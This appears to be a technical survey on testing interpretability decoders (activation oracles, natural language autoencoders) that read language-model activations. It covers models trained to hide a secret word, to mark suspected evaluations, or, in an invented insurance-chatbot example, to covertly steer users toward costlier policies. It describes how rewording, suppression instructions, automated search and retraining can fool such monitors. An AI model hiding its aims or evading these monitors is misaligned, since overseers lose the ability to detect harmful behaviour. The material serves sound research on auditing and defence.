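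Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests for information that is missing from the transcript. The tests check whether NLA descriptions reveal knowledge the model has not stated, show that a hint misled it, or show that it made something up without saying so. Scores on all the tests rose early in NLA training, but longer training could lower some of them. A developer who keeps training for better reconstruction may therefore end up with a worse auditing tool.

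A claim can also be true without any support from the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* separates whether a claim is true from whether the activation grounds it, which gives four cases. A test that checks answers only against the transcript can get two of them wrong, by crediting a lucky guess and by penalizing a decoder that correctly reports the subject model's misreading of the text. Getting the topic right is not enough either, since Denamganaï's rival accounts had the same topic as the true ones.

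### Models that keep a word secret

The twelve Taboo models in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* came from four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of each to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow", then applied NLAs trained on the original models. The descriptions named the concealed word at 14% to 27% of positions.

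The decoder could hardly have copied the right word, which appeared in only 3 of 384 transcripts. But the models also gave hints, and a decoder that recovered the hints could have guessed the word. The researchers therefore checked the part of each transcript before the reply, where the text was identical for all three copies of a model. The descriptions named the right word at 12% to 25% of positions in that part, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Because the same text led to three different answers, the difference must have come from the activations.

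The descriptions were less revealing than these figures suggest. The paper prints excerpts for three copies of Gemma 3 12B at the same token of the same question. One mentions trivia about the moon, another word associations for "ship", and the third vocabulary about snow and ice. All three present this as part of a quiz or word game, and none suggests that the model is hiding anything. An auditor who didn't know about the secret would have to notice that the moon, for example, had never come up in the conversation. Tests on these models can therefore show that a decoder recovers a concealed word, but not that it detects concealment.

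The choice of secret word affects the score. Blasi Núñez and colleagues had an NLA describe the difference between the activations of fine-tuned and original models. For Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with a *different* secret word. "Song" had a similar problem, which explains why these two words seemed so much easier to recover than most others.

Secret-word models are probably also easier to read than a model that acquired an aim naturally. Researchers have found that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations that are easy to detect, even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. A decoder that passes this test may still miss a trait that developed gradually during ordinary training.

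### A model that marks its suspicions

Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to write a section sign (§) when it takes a prompt for a test, which gives a separate known answer for each prompt instead of one secret word that stays the same in every conversation. They first trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about the X100 series, a fictional line of models that behave this way. They then trained it on examples of reasoning from which another model had removed any mention of tests or the sign.

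How often the sign appears depends on what the model is told about its situation. When the system prompt identified the model as an X100, the sign appeared in 5% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Adding a sentence that said this was an evaluation raised the rate to 94%, while a sentence saying it was not an evaluation lowered the rate below 1% on every dataset in that comparison. But the sign almost never appeared when the model was working as an agent with tools, even when the prompt announced an evaluation. The model is therefore a poor test case for agents, where a hidden suspicion of being evaluated might matter most.

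The researchers gave the oracle activations from eleven points between the start of the user's message and the first few tokens of the answer, always before the sign. They had trained the oracle on the original Qwen3.5-27B, so it had never learned what the sign meant. Instead of grading the oracle's sentences, they measured how strongly it favoured the word "evaluation" over "deployment", and checked whether this preference was stronger for prompts that later led to the sign.

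The oracle, the linear probes and the Jacobian lens all did best at the point just before the model began to reason. An earlier section gave median scores for the oracle and the probes, but the results for each set of prompts are more informative. The figures are AUCs for the best version of each method:

| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
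| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added cues) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers (requests edited to hint at a test) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

On WildChat, the probe and the lens found information in the activations that the oracle did not report, so the oracle did fail there. On Triggers, all three methods were close to guessing. The activations may not have contained the answer yet, in which case the result doesn't show a failure of the oracle. A test of how pressure affects this oracle would therefore have to leave out the Triggers prompts.

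The BBH scores have a different flaw, which is that every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973. A program that used only the first word would have beaten all three methods. The WildChat scores may have a milder version of the same problem, since a probe could respond to exam-like wording rather than to suspicion in the model.

### When the text gives the answer away

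That first word is an extreme case of a general problem that also makes text inversion a threat to any test. Activation oracles are trained heavily to recover text, because more than half of their training examples require predicting the words before or after an activation.

Text inversion can make a decoder look more robust than it is. Suppose a tester uses requests for help with a poisoning as test cases, and the decoder merely recovers each request and summarises it. If she trains the subject model to conceal its aims, the descriptions will stay the same because the requests haven't changed. She would conclude that the decoder had withstood the training, though it never decoded those aims. Text inversion can also make a decoder look fooled when it isn't. If an attacker rewords the request, the summary will change because the text has changed.

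Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues asked whether decoders provide *privileged* information, meaning information available from a model's internals but not by prompting it. In one of their tasks, the decoder had to name the currency of a country mentioned in a text. A decoder trained on Pan and colleagues' data read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and was right 79% of the time. This looks like a success, and a tester might well go on to check whether adversarial pressure lowers the score.

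An ordinary copy of Llama, given the text and the question but no activations, was right 82% of the time. The decoder's correct answers were therefore not evidence that it had read anything beyond the text.

A further step showed how the decoder could have managed this. The researchers trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations of a single layer. They passed its reconstructions to the ordinary copy of Llama, which again scored 82%. The activations therefore held enough of the text to answer the question, and a decoder that did nothing but text inversion could have scored just as well. (This doesn't prove that the decoder worked that way, only that the task can't tell.)

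Across six such tasks, the text-only model matched the trained decoder's average for Llama and beat it for Ministral 8B, 0.68 to 0.61. For Llama, the decoder beat the text-only model on both tasks about athletes, by 7 and 8 percentage points. Some of that lead may be due to style, because an answer had to appear within 20 tokens and the untrained model tended to be wordier.

A decoder can also answer from its own knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on biographies of invented people and tested the decoder on three versions of the task. When people's attributes matched what their names suggested, the decoder named the right country 72% of the time. The score fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes, and to zero when both names and attributes were made up. On the shuffled biographies, the decoder's answers agreed more with the stereotypes than with what the subject model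 had learned. Testing only the first version would therefore have measured how well the decoder guesses from names.

### Tests of the released Qwen3 oracles

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tested the published oracles for Qwen3 on problems where the nearby text does not contain the answer. In 77 readings taken while the model reasoned about mathematics and logic, a judge rated 49% of the answers vague or generic. When asked for specifics, the oracles confidently gave fabricated details. When asked to predict the result of a calculation before the model had written it, an oracle kept answering 10 or 12, whether the result was 138 or −8,369.

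In their neatest test, the researchers kept the text the same and changed only the model's state. Qwen3-32B worked on problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that fitted both kinds of problem. For each phrase, they gave the oracle the activations from both versions and asked it about missing information. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions for 53 of the 54 phrases, and it never identified what was missing. This counts against the oracle only if the activations at those phrases held the information, which a fresh probe would have to show.

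In another test, a user's stated preference changed the model's answer, and the model then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle separated these responses from uninfluenced ones with an AUC of 0.60. A probe scored 0.77, but it was evaluated on its own training examples, so that figure is probably too high. The test used only 20 prompts.

The oracles seemed to do better when asked why a model had suddenly changed course in its reasoning. About 10% of their answers were both specific and correct, but removing cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text eliminated half of these. The researchers then edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would change course for a different reason. Whenever an oracle updated its answer correctly, it had repeated a keyword from just before the tokens it was reading.

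The oracles were somewhat useful. When the researchers added a faint "pirate" direction to the model's activations, the oracle detected a change before a reader could see any difference in the text. Given four possible reasons for a change of course, it also chose the right one 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a model that saw only the same few tokens, although this test had just 15 questions.

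*Building Better Activation Oracles* accepts the criticism that oracles can give vague answers, invent details and rely on text inversion. Its remedies include training oracles on questions that can be answered from the activation but not by text inversion. The resulting oracles were easier to use but only marginally more capable. The project also released AObench, an open set of tests that should make new oracles easier to compare.

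### Five controls and the mistakes they prevent

Testers can use a text-only reader to avoid concluding that a decoder has read an activation when the text alone would have been enough to answer. The reader should be at least as capable as the decoder and have the same practice at giving short answers. Testers can then discard every case the reader gets right.

This matters even when the subject is deception. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens*, NLA descriptions for Llama 3.3 70B indicated deception at 4.5% of positions in lying replies and 0.6% in honest ones. However, 86% of all the positions with such descriptions came from the part of the dataset where the system prompt tells the model to lie, and most were in system messages. A text-only reader would presumably have flagged many of them too. Where possible, a tester should also keep the text identical while varying the model's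 state, as in the comparison of the three secret words.

Another error is to credit a decoder with finding something it would have reported for any model. To guard against this, the tester also runs the untouched base model on the same text and decodes its activations. If "book" appears there too, its appearance in the fine-tuned model is little evidence that fine-tuning put it there. This comparison works only for traits that fine-tuning introduced. For example, a base model that already suspects it is being tested can't serve as the control in a study of that suspicion.

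The decoder, too, should come from a version of the model without the trait. Otherwise it may already have the answer in its weights, as may have happened with the verbalizer in the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, or it may have learned to ignore the trait, as the matched oracles apparently had.

To check whether a decoder's answer depends on the activation, a tester can ask the same question with an activation from an unrelated passage and see whether the answer changes. An oracle that says 10 or 12 for every calculation would fail this test. The tester can also supply no activation, which Jakkli and colleagues recommend as a standard check. They had asked oracles about topics that Qwen3 censors, such as the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989. The oracles sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, apparently because their training had loosened the censorship they inherited. Their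 answers could therefore be true without reflecting what the subject model was processing.

Tests should include questions whose correct answer is no, or a tester may mistake a habit of saying yes for detection. With the neutral phrases, the oracle reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing. Its verdicts on the incomplete problems were almost identical, so a tester who used only those would have concluded that it detected well over half of them. Similarly, a decoder that calls everything harmless will look accurate on harmless cases and fooled on all the others, even though nothing has fooled it. Questions that assume there is a secret need particular care, because they make it hard for a decoder to answer that there is none.

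Repeated sampling keeps a tester from mistaking chance for the effect of pressure. Suppose a decoder gives the right answer 70% of the time at every position. If the tester asks the same question twice without changing anything, 30% of the answers that were right the first time will be wrong the second time. A tester who takes only one sample before applying pressure and one after would see these flips even if the pressure had no effect.

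Sampling an oracle several times also helps a tester judge how far to trust its answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* compared five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task, using four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters. For free-text answers, agreement among twenty samples gave the best-calibrated estimate and needed only five known secret words for tuning. When the tester could list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one directly was more accurate.

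A tester must count samples the same way throughout. Blasi Núñez and colleagues counted a word as mentioned if any of four samples contained it, which increases both false alarms and correct answers. If the samples were independent, their 40% for "book" would correspond to about 12% for a single sample. Agreement between samples doesn't prove that an answer is true, since an oracle that always answers 10 is perfectly consistent. But repeated samples do provide the decoder's ordinary error rate on each case, which the tester needs before she applies any adversarial pressure.

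## Applying pressure, measuring the effect and reporting it

Suppose a decoder correctly describes a deceptive model, someone retrains the model, and the descriptions become harmless. The retraining may have fooled the decoder. It may also have ended the deception, or moved the evidence to a layer the decoder doesn't read. A tester who has cases with known answers can usually tell these outcomes apart if she works in this order:

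1. State who the adversary is, what it knows and what it may change.
2. Fix the decoder, the questions and the judge that marks the answers.
3. Measure the error rate without pressure.
4. Apply pressure, starting with the weakest kind.
5. Confirm that the harmful behaviour survived.
6. Train a fresh probe to check whether the activations still hold the information.
7. Repeat the test with a decoder that nobody used in developing the pressure.

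An invented example illustrates these steps. Heron is an activation oracle for a chatbot that sells insurance. A tester has trained a copy of the chatbot to recommend the more expensive of two policies whenever a user seems unlikely to compare prices. The copy's replies read like ordinary advice, so the transcript doesn't reveal this behavior. The tester wants to know how easily someone could stop Heron from reporting it.

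### Naming the adversary

In research that tests image classifiers on deliberately altered pictures, a threat model is a description of the adversary. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. "Heron is robust" is such a claim. An experiment could refute the more specific claim that a broker who writes the chatbot's standing instructions can't hide the steering from Heron.

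An attack may aim for only one kind of error. Carlini and colleagues note that in malware detection, defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. Similarly, a tester looking for fooled decoders counts harmful cases that the decoder describes as harmless, and treats false alarms separately.

They advise assuming that the adversary knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret if she can easily replace it and nobody can work it out by querying the system. An auditor's random choice of tokens to decode would qualify, since she can choose new ones for every audit. A decoder's weights are a poor secret because replacing them means training another decoder.

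Heron's tester names two adversaries. One is a broker who earns commission on the more expensive policies and controls the chatbot's instructions but not its weights. The other is the developer, who controls the chatbot's training. Both adversaries know how Heron works but cannot alter it.

### What to fix beforehand

The tester next fixes everything she might later be tempted to adjust, including the decoder version, the layers and tokens it reads, the questions, and the judge (usually another language model) that decides whether an answer reports the harm.

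The judge needs its own test. Denamganaï first tested a judge on pairs of descriptions with known answers. It labeled 97.5% of identical pairs the same and all heavily corrupted pairs different. It then detected a change of meaning in only 48% of the rival accounts that were supposed to contain one false claim. Without this check, about half of the comparisons might have included no false account.

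Registering predictions in advance makes it harder to fit an explanation to the results. Denamganaï registered two predictions that were wrong. One was that fluent rivals would be harder to reject than mechanical edits. Kowalski and colleagues registered how precisely they needed to estimate the effect of task difficulty on activation control. Their margin of error was 0.027 instead of the planned 0.025, and they reported the miss.

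Heron's tester chooses the question "Why did the model recommend this policy?", which doesn't assume anything improper happened. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it reports steering. The tester runs Heron on 1,000 conversations with the original chatbot, which doesn't steer, and sets her threshold at the score that only ten answers exceed. On 400 conversations in which the altered chatbot steers, 300 answers score above the threshold. She then reruns Heron on those 300 conversations without changing anything, and 30 of the new answers score below the threshold.

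### Four levels of pressure

The levels differ in the access and effort they represent. Each needs a control, which is a comparable change that nobody designed to fool the decoder:

| Pressure | Access it represents | Effort | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Anyone who writes the input | Minutes | The original text, decoded again |
| Instructed suppression | Anyone who can instruct the subject model | Minutes | An equally long instruction about something else |
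| Automated search over inputs | Someone who can run the subject model and decoder many times | Hours or days of computing | Random changes of the same size |
| Training the subject model | The developer, or anyone who can fine-tune the weights | Days of computing, and expertise | Equal training on ordinary data |

The control matters most for training, since Duan found that ordinary fine-tuning often made probes less accurate. If Heron failed after the developer's training, the tester would need to know how often it fails after training of any kind.

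Starting with the weakest pressure saves work, because there is little reason to run the more demanding tests on a decoder that fails under rewording. No published study appears to have tested a decoder that writes English at all four levels of pressure. Li and colleagues tested up to automated search, but only on SAE features, and Kowalski and colleagues stopped at instructions.

### Pressure that adapts to the decoder

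A decoder may withstand pressure only because the tester chose an unsuitable attack. Carlini and colleagues write that researchers quickly showed most proposed defences for image classifiers to be ineffective, and they blame this largely on the difficulty of evaluating defences. Standard attacks with default settings suit older defences and may fail against a new one for reasons that a determined adversary could get around.

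*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls for adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs after the developers have completely specified the defence, using everything known about it. If the developers change the defence, the attacker must take the new version into account. The paper compares a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data. By the same comparison, repeatedly adjusting a decoder until it passes one fixed set of attacks is like training on the test set.

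The resulting errors can be large. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) re-examined nine defences that adjust themselves while in use, and the apparent robustness of four fell by more than half. Developers had added five of the nine to models that were already robust, and none of the five made its model more robust.

Adapting an attack begins with studying the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) covers thirteen defences, and for each one the researchers first read the original paper for reasons the defence might still fail. A tester of decoders would similarly start from the weaknesses of the decoder's family. A search designed to push SAE features below their cutoff is a poor test of an oracle, which has no cutoff.

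These lessons come mainly from image classifiers between 2018 and 2022. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a text, unlike a small change to a picture's pixels, which rarely affects what the picture shows. Testing a decoder also requires a judge to mark its free-text answers, and the judge can be wrong. But neither difference makes it safer to rely on an attack that ignores how the decoder works.

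The tester also needs evidence that her pressure was strong enough to succeed. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes building a deliberately vulnerable version of the defence and running the same attack on it. If the attack can't defeat that version, its failure against the real one is little evidence of robustness. The tester could train a copy of Heron to give harmless answers whenever a conversation mentions a certain city. If her search never finds this weakness, it is too weak to support a claim about Heron's robustness.

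Carlini and colleagues suggest checks that take less effort. The attack should succeed more often when the adversary is allowed to change more, and always succeed when the changes are unlimited. Doubling the length of a search should make no difference if the search was already long enough. If random changes succeed where the search failed, the tester can improve the search.

They also recommend counting a case as a failure if any attack succeeds on it. If two searches each flip 40% of the cases but never the same ones, an adversary who can use both will succeed on 80%.

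### The four measures

The flip rate is the share of cases that the decoder got right before the pressure and gets wrong under it. If F is the flip rate under pressure and F₀ is the flip rate under the matching control, the effect of the pressure is

net flip rate = F − F₀

Heron's answers changed in 30 of 300 cases when the tester simply asked again, so F₀ for rewording is 10%. If rewording flips 15% of the answers, the net flip rate is 5 percentage points.

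A decoder that reported steering in every conversation would have a flip rate of zero, so the tester must also count missed detections at a fixed false-alarm rate. She sets a threshold using harmless cases, as she did for Heron at 1%, and counts the harmful cases that score below it. The threshold must be the same for every conversation. Denamganaï points out that ranking accounts within each conversation, as in the test with rival accounts, effectively allows a different threshold for each conversation, but a deployed monitor has only one.

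The false-alarm rate must also suit the intended use. At 1%, a monitor that reads 100,000 harmless conversations a day raises 1,000 false alarms. Kowalski and colleagues note that real deployments use limits much stricter than 1%, which make evasion easier.

Behaviour retained is the share of cases in which the harmful behaviour continues under pressure. The tester has to establish this without the decoder. Malware evasion likewise counts only if the altered program is still malicious. Heron's tester repeats each conversation without the signs that the user is unlikely to compare prices. If the chatbot then recommends the cheaper policy, it was steering the user in the original conversation.

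Checks of this kind can remove many cases. Kowalski and colleagues excluded inaccurate copies, which removed almost no trials for some models but 32% for Olmo 3 7B.

Information retained compares fresh probes trained before and after the pressure. If A₀ is the probe's AUC before and A is the AUC after, a rough index is

information retained = (A − 0.5) / (A₀ − 0.5)

A fall from 0.95 to 0.90 gives 89%. This figure indicates how well the probe can find the content, and a different kind of probe might give a different result.

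The probe must also respond to the content itself. If the tester applies pressure only to harmful cases, the probe can score well by detecting the pressure, so she needs harmless cases under the same pressure. If she uses several fine-tuned models, she should train the probe on some of them and test it on others.

Bersia and Gaintseva did not separate the models this way for their main probes. In a further check, however, they trained probes on one kind of Taboo model and tested them on models with the same secret words but different fine-tuning. They report that the concept information transferred across these conditions, which is better evidence that the probes had found the word.

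### Telling a fooled decoder from a changed model

No single measure shows that a decoder is fooled. The tester has to combine the decoder's description with what she knows about the behaviour and the activations:

| Description under pressure | Harmful behaviour | Fresh probe | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Continues | Finds the content | The decoder is fooled |
| Harmless | Continues | Finds nothing | The content is elsewhere, or in a form the probe can't read |
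| Harmless | Has stopped | Finds the content | The model still represents the content but no longer acts on it |
| Harmless | Has stopped | Finds nothing | The model has lost the behaviour, and the description may be correct |
| Reports the harm | Continues | Finds the content | The decoder withstood this pressure |
| Reports the harm | Continues | Finds nothing | The decoder is guessing or inverting text, or can read something the probe can't |

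If the behaviour continues but the probe doesn't detect the content, the tester should try other layers, other tokens and a nonlinear probe before blaming the decoder. If the behaviour has stopped but the probe still detects the content, a decoder description that makes the activation sound harmless is incomplete. The auditor may still want to know the content is there, because the behaviour could return.

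Bersia and Gaintseva's matched oracles often missed a secret word that the base oracle found in the same subject models. This was a decoder failure, because neither missing content nor a change in the models' behaviour can explain the difference. The base oracle is more convincing evidence than a probe that the word was present, because it had never received activations from a Taboo model and so could not have learned to recognise individual models.

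If pressure fools one decoder, it may not fool others, so the tester repeats the test with a second decoder that wasn't used to develop the pressure. She first measures that decoder's ordinary error rate too. If the second decoder still reports the harm, an auditor could protect herself by using both decoders.

If both decoders fail, they may share a weakness. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used probes and an activation oracle on models that deny having a hidden goal. The same model was hardest for both methods, with the probe scoring 0.63 and the oracle 0.80. The paper also warns that an oracle, unlike a probe, may not be immune to collusion, because it shares so much with the base model. Two decoders built from copies of the same subject model would therefore be a weak check on each other.

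### How many cases are enough

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a decoder that chooses between two accounts does better than guessing. If its true accuracy is 60%, she needs

n = [1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.6 · 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

comparisons. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With fewer than about 190 comparisons, she could easily miss a real but modest ability.

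The comparisons must also be independent. Denamganaï's test of one-claim rivals had 201 comparisons, but they came from only 35 conversations. Denamganaï calculated the standard error across conversations and got 6.7 percentage points, which gave the 60.2% result a 95% interval that included 50%. If the comparisons had been independent, the standard error would have been about 3.5 points and the interval would have excluded 50%. The 201 comparisons gave only as much precision as about 53 independent ones. Reaching the 80% target would have taken about 120 conversations of the same kind.

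The true rate of failures or detections can be above zero even when a test finds none. In Kowalski and colleagues' suppression trials, the NLA mentioned the concept in 0 of 500. If the trials are independent and the true mention rate is p, the chance of seeing no mentions is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. This chance stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.6%, so the result is compatible with any mention rate up to about 0.6%.

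But those trials combined 50 sentences with only ten concepts. In the extreme case, all the trials for a concept succeed or fail together, so there are only ten independent observations and the upper limit rises to 26%. Kowalski and colleagues usually account for such grouping by resampling the sentences and concepts. That can't help here, because every resample of 500 zeros is also all zeros.

Detecting smaller differences between error rates takes more cases. To distinguish a flip rate of 15% from a control rate of 10%, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power, the tester needs about 690 cases in each group. She needs fewer if she uses the same cases in both groups and they tend to give the same result in each.

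A test also needs many harmless cases. With 100 of them, a measured false-alarm rate of 1% is based on a single false alarm. With 1,000, as in Heron's test, it is based on ten, and the true rate could still be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

### Heron's results

Heron's tester applies all four kinds of pressure. She counts flips and misses only in conversations where the chatbot continues to steer, and trains fresh probes for the same conversations and for harmless ones under the same pressure. These are her invented results:

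| Pressure | Behaviour retained | Flip rate | Control flip rate | Net flip rate (points) | Missed at 1% false alarms | Information retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 98% | 15% | 10% | 5 | 30% | 98% |
| Instructed suppression | 60% | 35% | 12% | 23 | 46% | 49% |
| Automated search | 90% | 60% | 14% | 46 | 68% | 96% |
| Training | 95% | 85% | 20% | 65 | 88% | 89% |

Without pressure, Heron missed 25% of the steering conversations. The miss rate was slightly higher with rewording, but the 95% interval for the net flip rate runs from about 0 to 10 percentage points, so rewording may have had no effect.

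Instructed suppression is harder to interpret because the chatbot stopped steering in 40% of the conversations and the probe found much less of the content in the rest. Some of Heron's harmless answers may therefore have accurately described activations that no longer held the content. The tester can't attribute all 23 points to Heron being fooled until she checks other layers.

Automated search and training both fooled Heron, since the steering continued and the probe could still find it. The tester then repeated both with an NLA that another team trained. Its net flip rate was 12 points under the search and 51 under the training. The search had mostly exploited something particular to Heron, while the training had changed the activations in a way that misled both decoders.

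### Full access and deployment

Whether the search result matters depends on who could run such a search. The tester had copies of both the chatbot and Heron. The broker has neither, so she runs the search on a similar public model and tries the resulting instructions on the real chatbot. Carlini and colleagues recommend such transfer tests because attacks developed on one model often work on another. With the transferred instructions, the net flip rate falls from 46 points to 9.

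She therefore concludes that Heron offers useful but limited protection against the broker and almost none against a developer who trains the chatbot to get harmless descriptions. The protection against the broker is limited because Heron misses a quarter of the cases even without pressure, and somewhat more when he tries to hide them. It also holds only while he has no copy of Heron and can't submit conversations to it. An auditor who relies on Heron would need evidence that nobody had used it, or a similar decoder, to train or select the chatbot.

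A decoder can be worth using even though someone with unlimited access can defeat it. Anyone who can retrain both the subject model and the decoder can make the decoder produce any description they like, but this is little evidence of how the decoder would perform in an audit where they can't. Carlini and colleagues write that an attack outside a defence's stated limits can be useful research but doesn't refute what its developers claimed.

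*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* recommends weighing gains in robustness against the computation they require, and suggests that a defence that needs a lot of computation could be worthwhile if it forces the attacker to use even more. Decoding every token instead of a random 50 might have this effect, since an adversary would have to mislead the decoder at every token.

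Tests with full access are still valuable because if a well-designed search fails under those conditions, adversaries with less access will probably fail too. They also matter because a model's developer always has full access to it and may put pressure on a decoder unintentionally, as described earlier.

Random testing may miss the resulting failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs. A search or training process that benefits from such a failure may find it much sooner.

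### What a report must disclose

Readers need enough detail to repeat the test, because outside checks are rare and laborious. Carlini and colleagues found about one paper re-examining earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones. They also report that one team spent five times as long rebuilding the defences it re-examined as attacking them, and they recommend releasing the code and trained models. A tester may have good reason to withhold inputs that fool a decoder in current use, but can still let an independent examiner run them.

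The report should disclose:

- the adversary's goal, knowledge and access, and who would have that access in practice;
- the version of the decoder, the layers, tokens and questions, the number of samples, and whether the tester fixed all of these before developing the pressure;
- the judge's instructions and its error rate on answers that people have marked;
- the decoder's error and false-alarm rates without pressure, and its flip rate under each control;
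- every kind of pressure the tester tried, including those that failed, with the computing time, the number of attempts and the results on a deliberately weakened decoder;
- how the tester confirmed that the behaviour had survived, and how many cases she excluded because it had not;
- the kind of probe, its accuracy before and after the pressure, and how she separated its training cases from its test cases;
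- the counts behind each percentage, the number of independent conversations, concepts or models, and intervals that allow for any grouping;
- the share of cases in which at least one attack succeeded, as well as the result of each attack;
- the results for the second decoder, and what it shares with the first in training data and starting weights;
- who ran and paid for the test, and whether they also developed the decoder or the subject model.

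## Changes that make descriptions easier to check

Developers whose decoder fails a test like Heron's can change the subject model, the decoder, how they read its answers or the activations they give it. Researchers have tried all four, mostly under ordinary conditions. They tested only one of the remedies below against an adversary, which could edit the description but not the activation.

### Training the subject model to be readable

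A developer can train the subject model to keep chosen content where a simple probe will find it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* does this with a method called RECAP. The developer picks some content, such as whether each of 64 words has appeared in the recent text, and attaches small linear classifiers for it to one layer. The subject model and the classifiers then train together to reduce

language-modelling loss + w · classifier loss

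The weight w sets how much the second term counts. When the classifiers can't find a word, this term changes the model's activations as well as the classifiers. Fresh probes measure the result because the model and its classifiers could have adapted to each other in a way that no other reader could use.

In a toy test, small models learned stories built from a template, so the researcher knew every fact in them. NLAs trained on ordinary versions of these models developed private codes in all five runs. For example, one description put a girl, Mia, at a market with a mirror, but in the story she was in a forest with a compass. Changing either false word still made the reconstruction worse. A reconstructor trained separately from that verbalizer depended far less on such words, which showed that the code was there. With RECAP, no run produced a code, and the descriptions stated the chosen content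 correctly almost every time.

The cost depends on how much content the developer chooses. These are the results for Pythia-160M, a small open language model:

| Words chosen | Added loss (nats) | AUC of a fresh probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 64 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

Adding x nats of loss multiplies a model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens, by eˣ. The increase is about 1% for a 64-word vocabulary, which was indistinguishable from zero in the experiment, and 15% to 22% for 512 words. Few developers would accept an increase of 15% or more, and 512 words is still a small vocabulary for an audit. Larger models have longer activation vectors, which might have room for more words, but the experiments did not include any larger models.

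With RECAP, a new verbalizer for Pythia was still right about only 44% of the chosen words it stated, up from 6% without RECAP. The probe was more reliable, so an auditor would do better to check the description against the probe than to trust the description alone.

The researcher tested this check against a simulated adversary that replaced a correct word in a description with an absent one, choosing the replacement that hurt the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87% of the penalty that a random false word incurs, leaving the score nearly useless for detecting false words. The probe still separated true words from false ones with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 on a model trained without RECAP. For words outside the chosen set, RECAP gave no protection: the AUC was 0.55 with it and 0.59 without it.

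The test did not cover an adversary who changes the activations, which is how most of the pressure described earlier works. A hostile trainer could leave out the classifiers, and even a well-meaning one could lose their benefit by accident. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of fine-tuning without the classifiers, though using them at every tenth step preserved most of it. The developer must also know, for every training text, whether the chosen content is present. Such labels are easy to get for words, but nobody has them for an aim like misleading a grader.

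### Showing the auditor what the decoder read

An oracle reads an activation and answers a question in one step, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether the reading or the answering failed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a method called AVPO. An inverter tries to reconstruct the source text from a single activation, without access to the question. A second language model, whose weights stay fixed, then answers the question from that text alone, which the auditor can also read.

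The inverter first learns to reproduce source texts. It then writes eight reconstructions of each text, and further training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely than the lower-scoring ones. The score gives 35% weight to whether a reader could recover the gist, 35% to whether they could recover a specific detail, and 30% to whether names and numbers match. Training on the better reconstructions without contrasting them with worse ones helped very little.

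On six kinds of short text, AVPO beat the strongest competing decoder by up to 17.1 percentage points on gist and 9.3 on detail. The same language model supplied the training rewards and marked the test, so part of the gain may reflect that judge's preferences. Zhao and colleagues used a different judge for harmful requests, and simple rules for names and sex in one-sentence summaries of patient notes:

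| Decoder | Intent of the request | Patient's name right | Patient's name invented | Patient's sex right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVPO | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Three trained question-answering decoders | 0.54–0.66 | 0.01–0.09 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Answering with no information | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

AVPO rarely invented a name, but it also rarely gave the right one, and it did no better than uninformed guessing on the patient's sex. Because it replaces many false claims with omissions, an auditor is less likely to follow a false lead but can still miss something harmful. After four or five rounds of preference training, 23% to 56% of the reconstructions also consisted largely of repeated phrases, up from at most about 2%.

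AVPO is designed for text inversion. It recovered the user's intent well, but anyone could have read that intent in the transcript. AVPO can help an auditor check whether another decoder's claim about the text has any basis in the activation, but it is little help in determining what the model is pursuing. Zhao and colleagues did not test it against an adversary.

### Giving the decoder more to read

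Bazzani and Mossing changed the NLA's input instead. A standard NLA reads one layer at one token. Their improved version for Qwen3-8B reads 28 layers at that token, plus a weighted summary of the activations at earlier tokens. The reconstructor still rebuilds only one layer. In a final 50 training steps, another model judges the descriptions and rewards true claims about the text.

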